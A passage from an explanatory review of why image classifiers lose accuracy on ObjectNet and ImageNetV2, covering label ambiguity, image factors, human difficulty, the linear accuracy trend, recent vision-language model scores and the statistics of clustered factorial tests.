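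Taesiri and colleagues also found that ObjectNet's useful crops are concentrated in the middle of the picture. Zooms on the centre succeeded up to 23 points more often than zooms on other regions, compared with 1 to 5 points on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to the tall, narrow shape of phone photographs. Standard software shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps a central square 224 pixels wide. This preserves 77% of a square picture but only 43% of a 9:16 phone picture. Zooming further into the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks, and Taesiri and colleagues conclude that clutter is a major reason for errors on ObjectNet.

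No one had listed the picture's shape as a factor, though it was obvious to anyone who had used one of the phones. It also shows that a condition can depend on the classifier's software as well as on the photograph. If a network took in the whole tall picture, the problem would instead be more clutter and smaller objects.

### Pictures with several right answers

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of labels for ImageNetV2. The researchers collected the top answers of 72 networks on 40,683 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers then judged all 182,597 distinct answers as right or wrong. About 18% of the original validation images had more than one correct label. A desk with a screen and a mug could have three, for example, and an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", a separate ImageNet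 class.

Five of the researchers also took the test. They trained for about two months, wrote a guide to the confusing classes, and had 100 example pictures per class to consult while they labelled 1,000 images from each set. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image. These are the percentages of images for which they and three networks gave any of the correct labels:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
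|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp (network trained partly on altered images) | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (network trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% |

All 72 networks still lost roughly 5 to 8 points, but none of the people lost more than one. Recht and colleagues' line predicts a top-1 loss of about 12 points for a ResNet-50. Its loss was 8.5 points when every valid answer was accepted, so this change in scoring removes perhaps 3.5 points. That reduction is a rough estimate, because the 8.5-point loss was measured on 1,000 images from each set and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

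The extra labels explain part of the accuracy loss when it is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio of error rates. A ResNet-50's top-1 error is about 24% on ImageNet and 36% on ImageNetV2, which is 1.5 times as high. When any valid label counts as correct, the error rates fall to 15.8% and 24.3%, and the ratio is still about 1.5. The new scoring removes about a third of the errors on each set, so the difference in points also shrinks by about a third. We would expect this even if images with several objects were no more of a problem in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet.

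The human scores rule out the explanation that the new pictures contain too little information to identify the object. They seem to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that workers ticked the original images more often than the new ones, but the two groups were doing different tasks. A paid worker glancing over a grid of pictures may pass over an odd-looking nail that a trained person with a guide and half a minute will identify correctly. The researchers were also marked correct for giving any valid label, while the workers voted on only one.

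The human figures warrant caution. All five people tested were also study authors, and three of them had reviewed the labels of these same images, although they stayed away from the data for six months before training. The other two hadn't seen the images, and their accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory probably doesn't explain the human figures. A true human loss of one or two points would still fit the data.

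Shankar and colleagues also recorded how long people took on each picture, which allows a small test of whether human difficulty explains the networks' loss. The median time was a minute or less for 756 of the ImageNet pictures and 714 of the ImageNetV2 ones. On these quick pictures, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.8% on ImageNet to 79.6% on ImageNetV2. By the formula for the mix term, the change in the share of quick pictures accounts for about half a point of the 8.5-point loss. Splitting the pictures into quick and slow is crude, but the networks clearly lose accuracy even on pictures that trained people find easy.

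Researchers knew long before ImageNetV2 that an image could have more than one correct label, which is why the ImageNet competition used top-5 scores. But they couldn't know how often this happened without going through the images.

### Sixteen labels for every ImageNet picture

The next candidates are conditions that neither test set recorded, such as texture or occlusion. For *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for 16 factors. They saw each image beside three typical examples of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked every way in which the image differed from the examples, such as pose, background, colour, size or lighting, and described the difference in words. Software then used the description to pick one main difference per image.

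A factor's error ratio is the error rate on images that differ mainly in that factor, divided by the overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means the factor has no effect on the error rate. For a Vision Transformer (a newer type of network) with 84% accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class). Pose, brightness and pattern raised the error rate little, if at all.

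The 2,200 models in the study had similar weak points, whatever their design or training method. Larger training sets raised accuracy across the factors, while special training for robustness did little. The effects varied with the object class. The Vision Transformer had trouble with partly hidden snakes but not with partly hidden clothes and household goods. For those, dark pictures and unusual textures were more of a problem.

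Pose was harmless here, although rotation had the largest effect in the ObjectNet breakdown. The breadth of the "pose" label may explain the difference. Annotators ticked it for about 80% of the images, because hardly any two photographs show an object from exactly the same side. The label covers both a chair turned slightly to the left and one lying on its back, though people rarely upload photographs of the second kind. These labels would not register a change from mild to extreme poses, so any accuracy loss it caused would be counted in the residual.

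ImageNet-X gives the old test set's mix of factors and the accuracy at each level, information that ObjectNet lacks. The mix in ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 is still unknown, but the old accuracies limit how far a changed mix could lower accuracy. The Vision Transformer's error ratio on its worst factor is 2.11, so on a test set made up entirely of that factor, it would be wrong on 34% of images instead of 16%. That 18-point drop is less than half of the ObjectNet drop.

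Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts that a network with 84% accuracy on ImageNet will lose about 11 points on ImageNetV2. Texture, occlusion and subcategory could produce that loss only if they were the main difference in about 60% of the new images, compared with 2% in ImageNet. The team that compared the two sets by eye over 33 rounds is very unlikely to have missed such a change. The sixteen factors might still explain more of the loss if several of them together lower accuracy much more than any one alone, or if finer levels of the factors were available.

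Some of the high error ratios may reflect wrong labels rather than failures of recognition. Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's labels with corrected ones from other research and found that the originals were least accurate for the same factors the best models had difficulty with. An annotator may have mislabeled an unusual breed of dog, for example, so that a network's correct answer was counted as an error.

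Idrissi and colleagues listed the sixteen factors in ImageNet-X before they collected the labels, then checked the list against annotators' one-word summaries. Each of the twenty most common summaries, such as "close-up", "grass" and "top-view", fitted one of the factors. So people can name the common differences between photographs in advance. The check is weaker evidence about rare differences. "Coffee" would not be among the twenty most common summaries, although the contents of a mug changed a network's answer in Leclerc and colleagues' rendered scenes.

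ObjectNet's makers planned to add occlusion as the next factor. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) announced a version that would vary how much of an object is hidden and which parts. In preliminary experiments, models adapted fairly easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion, perhaps because the outline of a pasted patch is easy to detect. Tests that use rendered or edited occlusion could therefore underestimate the problem.

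More recent work tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) generates test images automatically and finds significant weaknesses in 21 such models. It traces them mainly to the step that translates visual features into a form the language model can use. Because it tests newer systems on newly made images, it doesn't show how much each factor contributes to the accuracy drop on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Automatically labelling the same factors in both an old test set and a new one might show this, provided the labeller didn't make more mistakes on the unusual pictures.

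### How long people need to look

ObjectNet's photographs may also be harder for everybody. In the preliminary test of 2019, people named the objects with about 95% accuracy. That figure is only loosely comparable with a classifier's accuracy because, as Borji points out, people had to mention the objects present in the scene, which is easier than picking the one the photographer had in mind. While drawing his boxes, Borji also found some wrong labels and some photographs, including ones of a tennis racket and a shovel, that he thought people couldn't recognise. This is consistent with 95% accuracy, since a 5% error rate over 50,000 photographs would still leave 2,500 errors.

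Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured difficulty more carefully. They took 50 object classes and 50 pictures of each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, and cropped every picture to a square around the object. Online workers saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed to interrupt processing, and the worker then chose one of the 50 class names. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of them chose the correct class.

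After faulty pictures were removed, the study had 200,382 answers for 4,771 pictures. The mix of difficulty was nearly the same in the two sets, with just under 90% of the pictures in each being easy for people. The mix term in the formula is therefore close to zero, and human difficulty explains almost none of the ObjectNet drop.

Networks were less accurate on images that people needed more time to recognize, and the gap between the networks' ImageNet and ObjectNet scores widened on those images. People showed no such gap. Twelve people who took the test in a laboratory were close to 100% accurate with 10 seconds of viewing, compared with about 90% for people online, where distractions were more likely.

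Viewing time and selection frequency are both human judgements about pictures, but viewing time explains almost none of the accuracy loss on ObjectNet, while selection frequency explains most of the loss on ImageNetV2. Cropping may be part of the reason. Mayo and colleagues wanted to measure how hard an object is to recognise once found, and they note that their crops remove clutter. If clutter causes much of ObjectNet's difficulty, viewing time would miss that part. Selection frequency came from uncropped pictures and also reflects whether people consider something a good example of its class.

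It isn't clear what makes a picture hard for people. The factors in ImageNet-X did not correlate with viewing time. Three measurements taken from a network did: how late in training it learns a picture, how deep in the network its final answer first appears, and how small a change to the picture is enough to change that answer. But together they sorted pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy. After looking through the pictures, Mayo and colleagues thought the hard ones were "atypical in innumerable different ways".

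That makes viewing time an unusual cause. A designer can measure it before running any classifier, at a cost the authors estimate at some hundreds of dollars for a sample of a dataset. But nobody can tell a photographer to take a picture that needs 150 milliseconds of viewing. Like selection frequency, viewing time can be used to sort existing photographs, but it doesn't show what to change in them.

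### Why the recovered points do not add up

These results can't simply be added, because their total would exceed the whole drop on ObjectNet, which is 40 to 45 points. In the factor breakdown, rotation, viewpoint and room account for up to about 25 points, if the gaps are symmetric and the gains add. Borji's own runs give another 20 to 30 for boxes, which brings the total to 45 to 55.

The main problem is that the factors overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. Suppose a network gets 60 out of 100 photographs wrong. Cropping each photograph to a box around the object would correct 25 of these errors, and accepting any object in the picture as an answer would correct 10. If 8 of those 10 are photographs where the network named a neighbouring object that the box cuts away, the two changes together correct 27 errors, not 35. Cropping also overlaps with the room factor, because it removes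 most of the washroom. It may also make odd rotations easier to handle, since the network no longer has to find the object first.

The studies also start from different baseline accuracies. Taesiri and colleagues report 36.2% on ObjectNet for a ResNet-50, while Barbu and colleagues reported 29% for the larger ResNet-152. The chance level that Taesiri and colleagues give implies that their network had only 113 possible answers, which presumably explains its higher score. This seven-point difference between two ways of scoring is half the size of the gain that Borji measured against the published figures.

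The studies also used different networks. Borji's dated from 2012 to 2019, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over more than a hundred, and the smallest losses in Shankar and colleagues' table are for networks far more accurate than a ResNet-50. A network that already handles clutter well has little to gain from a bounding box.

The sum is more misleading on ImageNetV2 because it nearly equals the whole accuracy loss. Selection frequency explains 8.1 points in the fitted model and extra valid labels explain about 3.5, for a total of about 11.6 of the 11.7 points lost. But both figures may include the same loss on crowded pictures. The 3.5 also comes from one network and a small sample, and the people who collected the two figures asked different questions about the pictures.

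A factorial test of the corrections would avoid the problem. It would run the same networks on the same pictures from both test sets, applying each correction alone and in every combination. Much of the material for ImageNetV2 already exists, since Engstrom and colleagues collected forty votes per picture and Shankar and colleagues judged the labels. For ObjectNet, Borji has published his boxes, but the analysis would also need the missing room, rotation and viewpoint labels.

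## Why models keep their ranking, and how large the gaps are now

The studies of ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 tested many different networks, and the total drop in accuracy depends very little on a network's design. Two networks trained on ImageNet that score the same on the original test set score almost the same on ImageNetV2, and similarly on ObjectNet. Networks trained on much larger and more varied collections don't follow this pattern. By 2025, the best of them had closed most of the ObjectNet gap and about half of the ImageNetV2 gap.

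### A line through the standard networks

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used edited pictures, with added blur, noise or artificial fog. Others used new photographs, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. For the ObjectNet comparison, they calculated ImageNet accuracy on only the 113 classes the two datasets share. They focused on 78 standard classifiers, which were trained only on ImageNet's training photographs and had no special protection against unfamiliar pictures.

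They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the new pictures against its accuracy on the original ones, after replacing every accuracy a with log(a/(1 − a)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. The standard classifiers then lay close to a straight line. The line's r², the share of the variation in new accuracy it accounts for, was 0.95 for ObjectNet and 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2.

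The r² is this high partly because the classifiers vary widely in accuracy, from AlexNet to networks more than 20 points better. The same scatter among networks of nearly equal accuracy would give a much lower r². The order at the top is also less certain than the line suggests. On ImageNetV2, PNASNet fell from first to third place and NASNet-A rose from fourth to first, but both classified 72.2% of the images correctly.

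The line makes it possible to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of a network that falls from 80% to 75% on new pictures and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on the new pictures but loses almost three times as much. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of classifier f on the original and new test sets, and β(x) is the new accuracy that the line predicts for a standard classifier with original accuracy x. On ImageNetV2, a standard network with an original accuracy of 80% scores about 69%, so one that scored 72% would have an effective robustness of 3 points.

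By this measure, most attempts to make classifiers robust had achieved little. The study included 86 classifiers with special designs or training, such as training on distorted pictures. Many classified distorted pictures more accurately, but this improvement hardly carried over to new photographs. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes calculated to make a network misclassify, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

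### One difficulty per image, one skill per model

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model for such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's chance of getting the image right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. That chance is 50% when the classifier's skill equals the image's difficulty, and 84% when skill exceeds difficulty by 1.

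Suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the images. To find it, let Z be a random draw from the standard bell curve. Φ(s − τ) is the chance that Z is below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that Z + τ is below s. For a randomly chosen image, Z + τ is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so it is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

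accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Now undo Φ by writing t for Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on the bell curve that has this share below it. Then t = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. With two test sets there are two such equations, and eliminating s gives

t₂ = u·t₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

Skill no longer appears, so every classifier lies on the same line. The transformation differs from the one Taori and colleagues used, but the two have nearly the same shape over most of the range.

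Suppose σ is 0.75 in both sets, which makes the square root 1.25, and the average difficulty is 0 in the original set and 0.4 in the new one. A weak classifier with skill 0.2 scores Φ(0.16), or 56.4%, on the original set and Φ(−0.16), or 43.6%, on the new one. A strong classifier with skill 1.2 drops from Φ(0.96), or 83.1%, to Φ(0.64), or 73.9%. The weak classifier loses about 13 points and the strong one about 9, but t falls by 0.32 for both.

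Real classifiers behave in much the same way. The accuracies in this table are from Recht and colleagues, and the last column is the fall in t calculated from them:

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) | Fall in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than AlexNet) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
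| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On this scale, a line through AlexNet and PNASNet alone predicts an accuracy of 66.7% for ResNet-152 on ImageNetV2, within half a point of its actual score.

The reproduced CIFAR-10 test set is an even clearer case. The seven classifiers in Recht and colleagues' main table lost between 2.9 and 12.5 points, but t fell by 0.42 to 0.47 for all of them. The same shift in difficulty produces only a small loss for the best network because its accuracy is close to 100%, and few pictures are near enough to the limit of its skill for the shift to make it get them wrong.

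This also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument against tuning as the cause of the accuracy loss, because an equal drop in t for every network would still make the most accurate ones lose the fewest points. A weaker form of the argument still holds. If tuning had inflated the newer networks' scores, t should have fallen further for those networks. It did not on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it fell slightly further, by an amount close to the sampling error.

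### What a shared shift leaves open

The line suggests that most of the drop, including the part the known causes don't explain, is common to all the standard classifiers. If each design had its own weakness on the new pictures, the points would scatter widely around the line. Instead, the classifiers score as if every picture were harder by about the same amount.

The extra difficulty could have several physical causes. In the example, the 0.4 could be the sum of 0.1 for dim light, 0.2 for clutter and 0.1 for unusual objects, and the line would be the same. If many small, independent conditions each made a picture a little easier or harder, we would even expect difficulty to follow a normal distribution. The model requires only that the classifiers be sensitive to these conditions in the same proportions. That is plausible for networks that learned from the same 1.2 million photographs,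 and ImageNet-X found similar weak points across 2,200 models. Other assumptions about difficulty would also produce a straight line.

The line also doesn't show how much the pictures within a set differ in difficulty. The two classifiers in the example would have the same accuracies they have now if every picture in each set were equally hard (σ = 0) and the average shift were 0.32, or if the spread were σ = 3 and the shift about 1. In the first case, difficulty doesn't vary within a cell, while in the second, most pictures are either almost certain to be classified correctly or almost certain to be misclassified. Testing more classifiers wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because overall accuracies are the same in both.

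### Where the line holds and where it fails

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations beyond ImageNet, in variants of CIFAR-10, rendered objects in new poses, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relation hardly depended on the network's design, the size of its training set or how long it was trained. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue images. They propose a theory in which the data follow multidimensional bell curves whose spread changes in the new test set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) points out that this theory makes no assumptions about the classifier. It therefore can't explain why a particular way of training would move a network off the line.

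The way collectors choose pictures for a test set can also break the linear trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy. The plots for ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, whose collectors did not select pictures by a classifier's mistakes, have no such bend.

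The relation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies training data with wrong labels and with nuisance features, which are details of the input that have no bearing on the right answer. A classifier that fits the wrong labels can come to depend on these details, which may do no harm on the original test set but cause errors when the details change. The paper proves conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on new data, and reports cases where higher original accuracy goes with lower new accuracy. ImageNet has some wrong labels, but standard classifiers with higher accuracy on its original test set also had higher accuracy on new data, so the conditions for a reversal evidently don't hold there.

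*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another case where the line fails, for data pooled from several sources whose mix of labels changes between training and use. It measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Across five training runs from different random starting points, worst-group accuracy on the original data did not predict worst-group accuracy on the new data, but the size of the change in the mix did. Five runs of one method probably differ little in accuracy, though, so this is a harsh test of the line. Five standard ImageNet classifiers with nearly equal accuracy might also show no correlation.

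The most capable general models of 2026 can still keep their order on a harder test. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes a test of 24 visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and paper folding, in a standard and an altered version. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% to 80.6%, Gemini 4 Argon from 87.6% to 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The losses range from 12 to almost 23 points, but t, the probit of accuracy, falls by 0.54 to 0.59 for all three. Three models are too few to establish a linear trend, and the test measures puzzle solving rather than object recognition. Still, the figures illustrate that comparing losses in percentage points can mislead when models start from different accuracies.

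### More data, or different data

The clearest exceptions on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are networks with much more training data. In the study of 204 classifiers, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. One trained using 300 million pictures from Google's private JFT collection had 1.1, losing 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below the line.

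The number of pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues tested this by training networks on between a half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's training set, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but the networks stayed on the line. Smaller random samples of ImageNet have the same typical framing and backgrounds as the whole, so the experiment changed the amount of data but not its kind. They note that extra data might help only beyond ImageNet's size, which their experiment could not show.

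CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, is a larger exception. *Feature contamination* (2024) says it has a reputation for remarkable robustness to shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. CLIP-style models learn from far more varied pictures than the standard networks do, and unlike those networks, they can also classify without any training on ImageNet's labels.

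This second ability is called zero-shot classification. One network turns each class name into a list of numbers, and another turns the photograph into a list of the same length. The software multiplies each name's list with the photograph's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and picks the name with the highest total, as *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) explains. A linear probe instead keeps the image network fixed and trains a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

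### The scores of 2025

The newest developers' figures for all three test sets appear to come from two Meta papers. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, present a CLIP-style network, PE, trained on 5.4 billion pictures with captions and then on 22 million videos. They compare its zero-shot accuracy with that of Google's SigLIP 2 and LiT-22B. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, present a network that learns from pictures without captions or labels, and compare it with others using linear probes. The last column is again calculated from the published accuracies:

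| Network | Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (113 classes) | Fall in t, ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiT-22B | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 0.20 |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 0.20 |
| PE | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 0.20 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 0.33 |
| PE | Linear probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 0.34 |
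| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 0.30 |

The accuracy gap on ImageNetV2 has narrowed since 2019, when classifiers lost 11 to 14 points. Zero-shot classifiers now lose about 5 points, and linear probes lose 7 to 8. But t falls by 0.30 to 0.34 for the linear probes, almost the same as the 0.31 to 0.36 for the older classifiers, which suggests that the probes' progress comes mostly from higher accuracy in general. Only the zero-shot classifiers have a clearly smaller fall in t.

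PE appears in both halves of the table, so its results show how training on ImageNet's labels affects the same image network. The linear probe raises accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet but only 1.4 on ImageNetV2, and lowers it by 8 points on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 has the same pattern. A last layer trained on ImageNet's photographs presumably learns which backgrounds, framings and borderline examples go with each label there, and some of this is useless or harmful on other test sets. So at least part of the remaining drop seems to come from fitting the classifier to ImageNet.

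The comparison on ObjectNet isn't exact, because two teams produced the scores with different software, and the number of answers the classifiers could choose from may have differed. This is less of a concern for ImageNetV2, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that classifiers differ in a single skill. In the model of Recht and colleagues, a more skilful classifier does better on every test set, so no change to a network could raise its score on ImageNet and lower it on ObjectNet. The single-skill model fits networks trained on the same data, but not networks trained on different data.

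### Has the ObjectNet gap closed?

PE's zero-shot accuracy is higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that the gap has closed or reversed, because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet score covers only the 113 classes the two datasets share. Calculating the accuracy drop requires PE's accuracy on ImageNet pictures of those 113 classes, which the table doesn't include.

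That accuracy can't exceed 100%, so PE's drop is at most 11.8 points, compared with 40 to 45 points in 2019. On the transformed scale, the drop from 71% to 25% that Mayo reported in 2019 is a fall in t of about 1.2. For PE to fall by the same amount, it would have to be right on about 99% of the ImageNet pictures of these classes, which is hard to believe given its overall score and the wrong labels in ImageNet. Most of the 2019 gap has therefore gone, but a difference of several points could remain.

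The conditions of the test have also become easier in some respects:

- The networks of 2019 chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a zero-shot classifier may receive only the 113 overlap names. When Bolya and colleagues tested PE on all 313 ObjectNet classes, its accuracy was 79.0%, and SigLIP 2 scored 78.1%.
- Zero-shot classifiers depend on how somebody words the class names. For ImageNet, Bolya and colleagues combined each name with dozens of phrases, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of the hard to see".
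- They ran each test set once with a central crop and once with the whole picture squashed into a square, then reported the better score. For tall phone photographs, squashing keeps everything that a central crop cuts off.

They applied the same rule to the other models they ran themselves, so it shouldn't affect the ranking much, but it makes a comparison with 2019 less exact.

Developers now also use ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 when choosing how to train models. Bolya and colleagues judged each change to their training method partly by its effect on average accuracy across six test sets, including these two. More varied cropping, brightness and mirroring of the training pictures, for example, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Choosing changes this way can create an adaptivity gap on these test sets too.

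The test pictures may have entered the training data. ImageNetV2's photographs were on Flickr for years before anyone collected them, and PE learned from public web pictures. ObjectNet's photographs were new in 2019, but later training sets could have included copies. ObjectNet's makers put a red border around every picture to help developers find such copies. Bolya and colleagues removed the border before testing.

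Memorisation alone could explain the improvement only if networks had memorised a large share of the test pictures. The 2019 line predicts that a standard network with PE's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet would score about 75% on ImageNetV2. To reach 80%, that network would need to have memorised about a fifth of the test pictures. On ObjectNet, a network that could recognise 60% of unseen pictures would need to have memorised about 70% of the collection to score 88%.

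Training data chosen to suit ImageNet can raise scores even if it contains no test pictures, and this kind of overlap is harder to rule out. Bolya and colleagues suspect that Google's JFT collection is "likely tuned for ImageNet", meaning that its developers shaped the data with ImageNet's classes in mind. Siméoni and colleagues openly gave DINOv3 the same advantage by mixing ImageNet's training photographs into its data. They also used the ImageNet validation set to choose the settings of their linear probes, so the probes' ImageNet scores may be slightly too high, and the gaps to ImageNetV2 slightly too large.

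## What unexplained variation does to the results of a factorial test

Clutter, lighting and the choice of object affect the results of a factorial test even if nobody records them. They make the estimated factor effects less certain than they would seem from the number of images, and the estimate for a listed factor can include the influence of an unlisted one. A prediction for new photographs can also be wrong even if every factor effect used to make it is exactly right.

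### Many images of a few scenes

Suppose a test has three factors with two levels each, giving 8 cells. For each cell, the researchers find 20 scenes, such as 20 different people's kitchen counters, and take 25 images of each. That makes 160 scenes and 4,000 images. The classifier's average accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy varies between scenes in the same cell, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It might be right on 50% of the images of one counter and 90% of the images of another.

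A main effect compares the average accuracy in four cells with the average in the other four, or 2,000 images with 2,000. If all the images were independent, its standard error would be

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or 1.45 points, and its 95% interval would be plus or minus 2.8 points.

But a classifier that misses a mug on one dark counter will probably miss it in the next picture of that counter too. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between scenes. Here it is 0.20² / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.19. The design effect is the number by which the resemblance multiplies the variance of an average. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a survey of patients grouped by medical practice, gives the standard formula:

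design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the number of observations per group. With 25 images per scene, the design effect is 5.6. The interval grows by the square root of that, to plus or minus 6.7 points. By the formula for correlated pass-or-fail results in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), 25 images of one scene carry as much information as 4.5 independent ones.

A measured effect of 5 points would look well established with the narrow interval but could easily be chance with the wide one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates the same error on real classifier scores. Treating 90 related comparisons as independent overstated the sample size about tenfold and made a nonsignificant difference statistically significant, although its average size had not changed.

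Taking more images of the same scenes reduces only part of the variance of the main effect. That variance is 2 × (0.04 + 0.17/m)/S, where 0.04 is the variance between scenes, 0.17 is the variance within them, m is the number of images per scene, and S is the number of scenes on each side of the comparison. Increasing m shrinks only the 0.17/m term.

| Scenes per cell | Images per scene | Total images | Interval for a main effect (points) |
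|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 800 | ± 8.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 4,000 | ± 6.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 16,000 | ± 6.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 4,000 | ± 3.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 4,000 | ± 2.8 |

Detecting an interaction requires even more scenes. With the original 20 scenes per cell, the difference between the effect of background in views from above and its effect in views from the side has an interval of plus or minus 13.4 points, so the test would usually miss an interaction of 10 points.

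The example's interval is 2.4 times as wide as the naive one, which is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared correct and naive standard errors for language models on three sets of questions. The correct standard error was 1.10 times the naive one for one reading test, 1.88 times for maths problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times for another reading test, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Even a low correlation within groups can matter if the groups are large. In *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a correlation of 0.055 produced a design effect of 6.4 because each doctor contributed 100 patient visits.

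In satellite images, neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Young (2026) proves in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* that the effective number of samples in an image n pixels wide and n pixels high is proportional to n²/r², where r is the distance over which pixels resemble each other. A million-pixel image with an r of 10 pixels therefore contains roughly 10,000 independent samples.

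### A hand that appears only in some rotations

Nobody told ObjectNet's workers how to keep an object in position, so some held it and others propped it up. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of upright objects and 75% of tilted ones when no hand is visible, and a visible hand lowers accuracy by 20 points. Suppose also that upright objects stand by themselves, but workers hold 60% of the tilted ones. Accuracy on tilted objects is then 75 − 0.6 × 20, or 63%. The measured rotation effect is 17 points, of which 12 come from the hand. A larger test would give the same 17 points with a narrower confidence interval.

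Random assignment balances phone quality and the habits of workers who hold every object, but it does not balance hands that appear because workers hold the object to rotate it. The 17-point accuracy loss is right for people who tilt objects by hand at home, but it would be misleading for a warehouse where cameras photograph tilted objects lying in a bin.

Blocking means comparing the levels of a factor within the same scene or object, so that differences between scenes or objects cancel. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* illustrates this with a farm trial that plants several kinds of seed in each field. A good field then helps every kind of seed, which makes the comparison between seeds more precise. In the example with 160 scenes, suppose the researchers split each scene's 25 images about equally between upright and tilted objects.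 The interval for rotation shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.6 if rotation has the same effect in every scene, and to 3.0 if its effect varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points.

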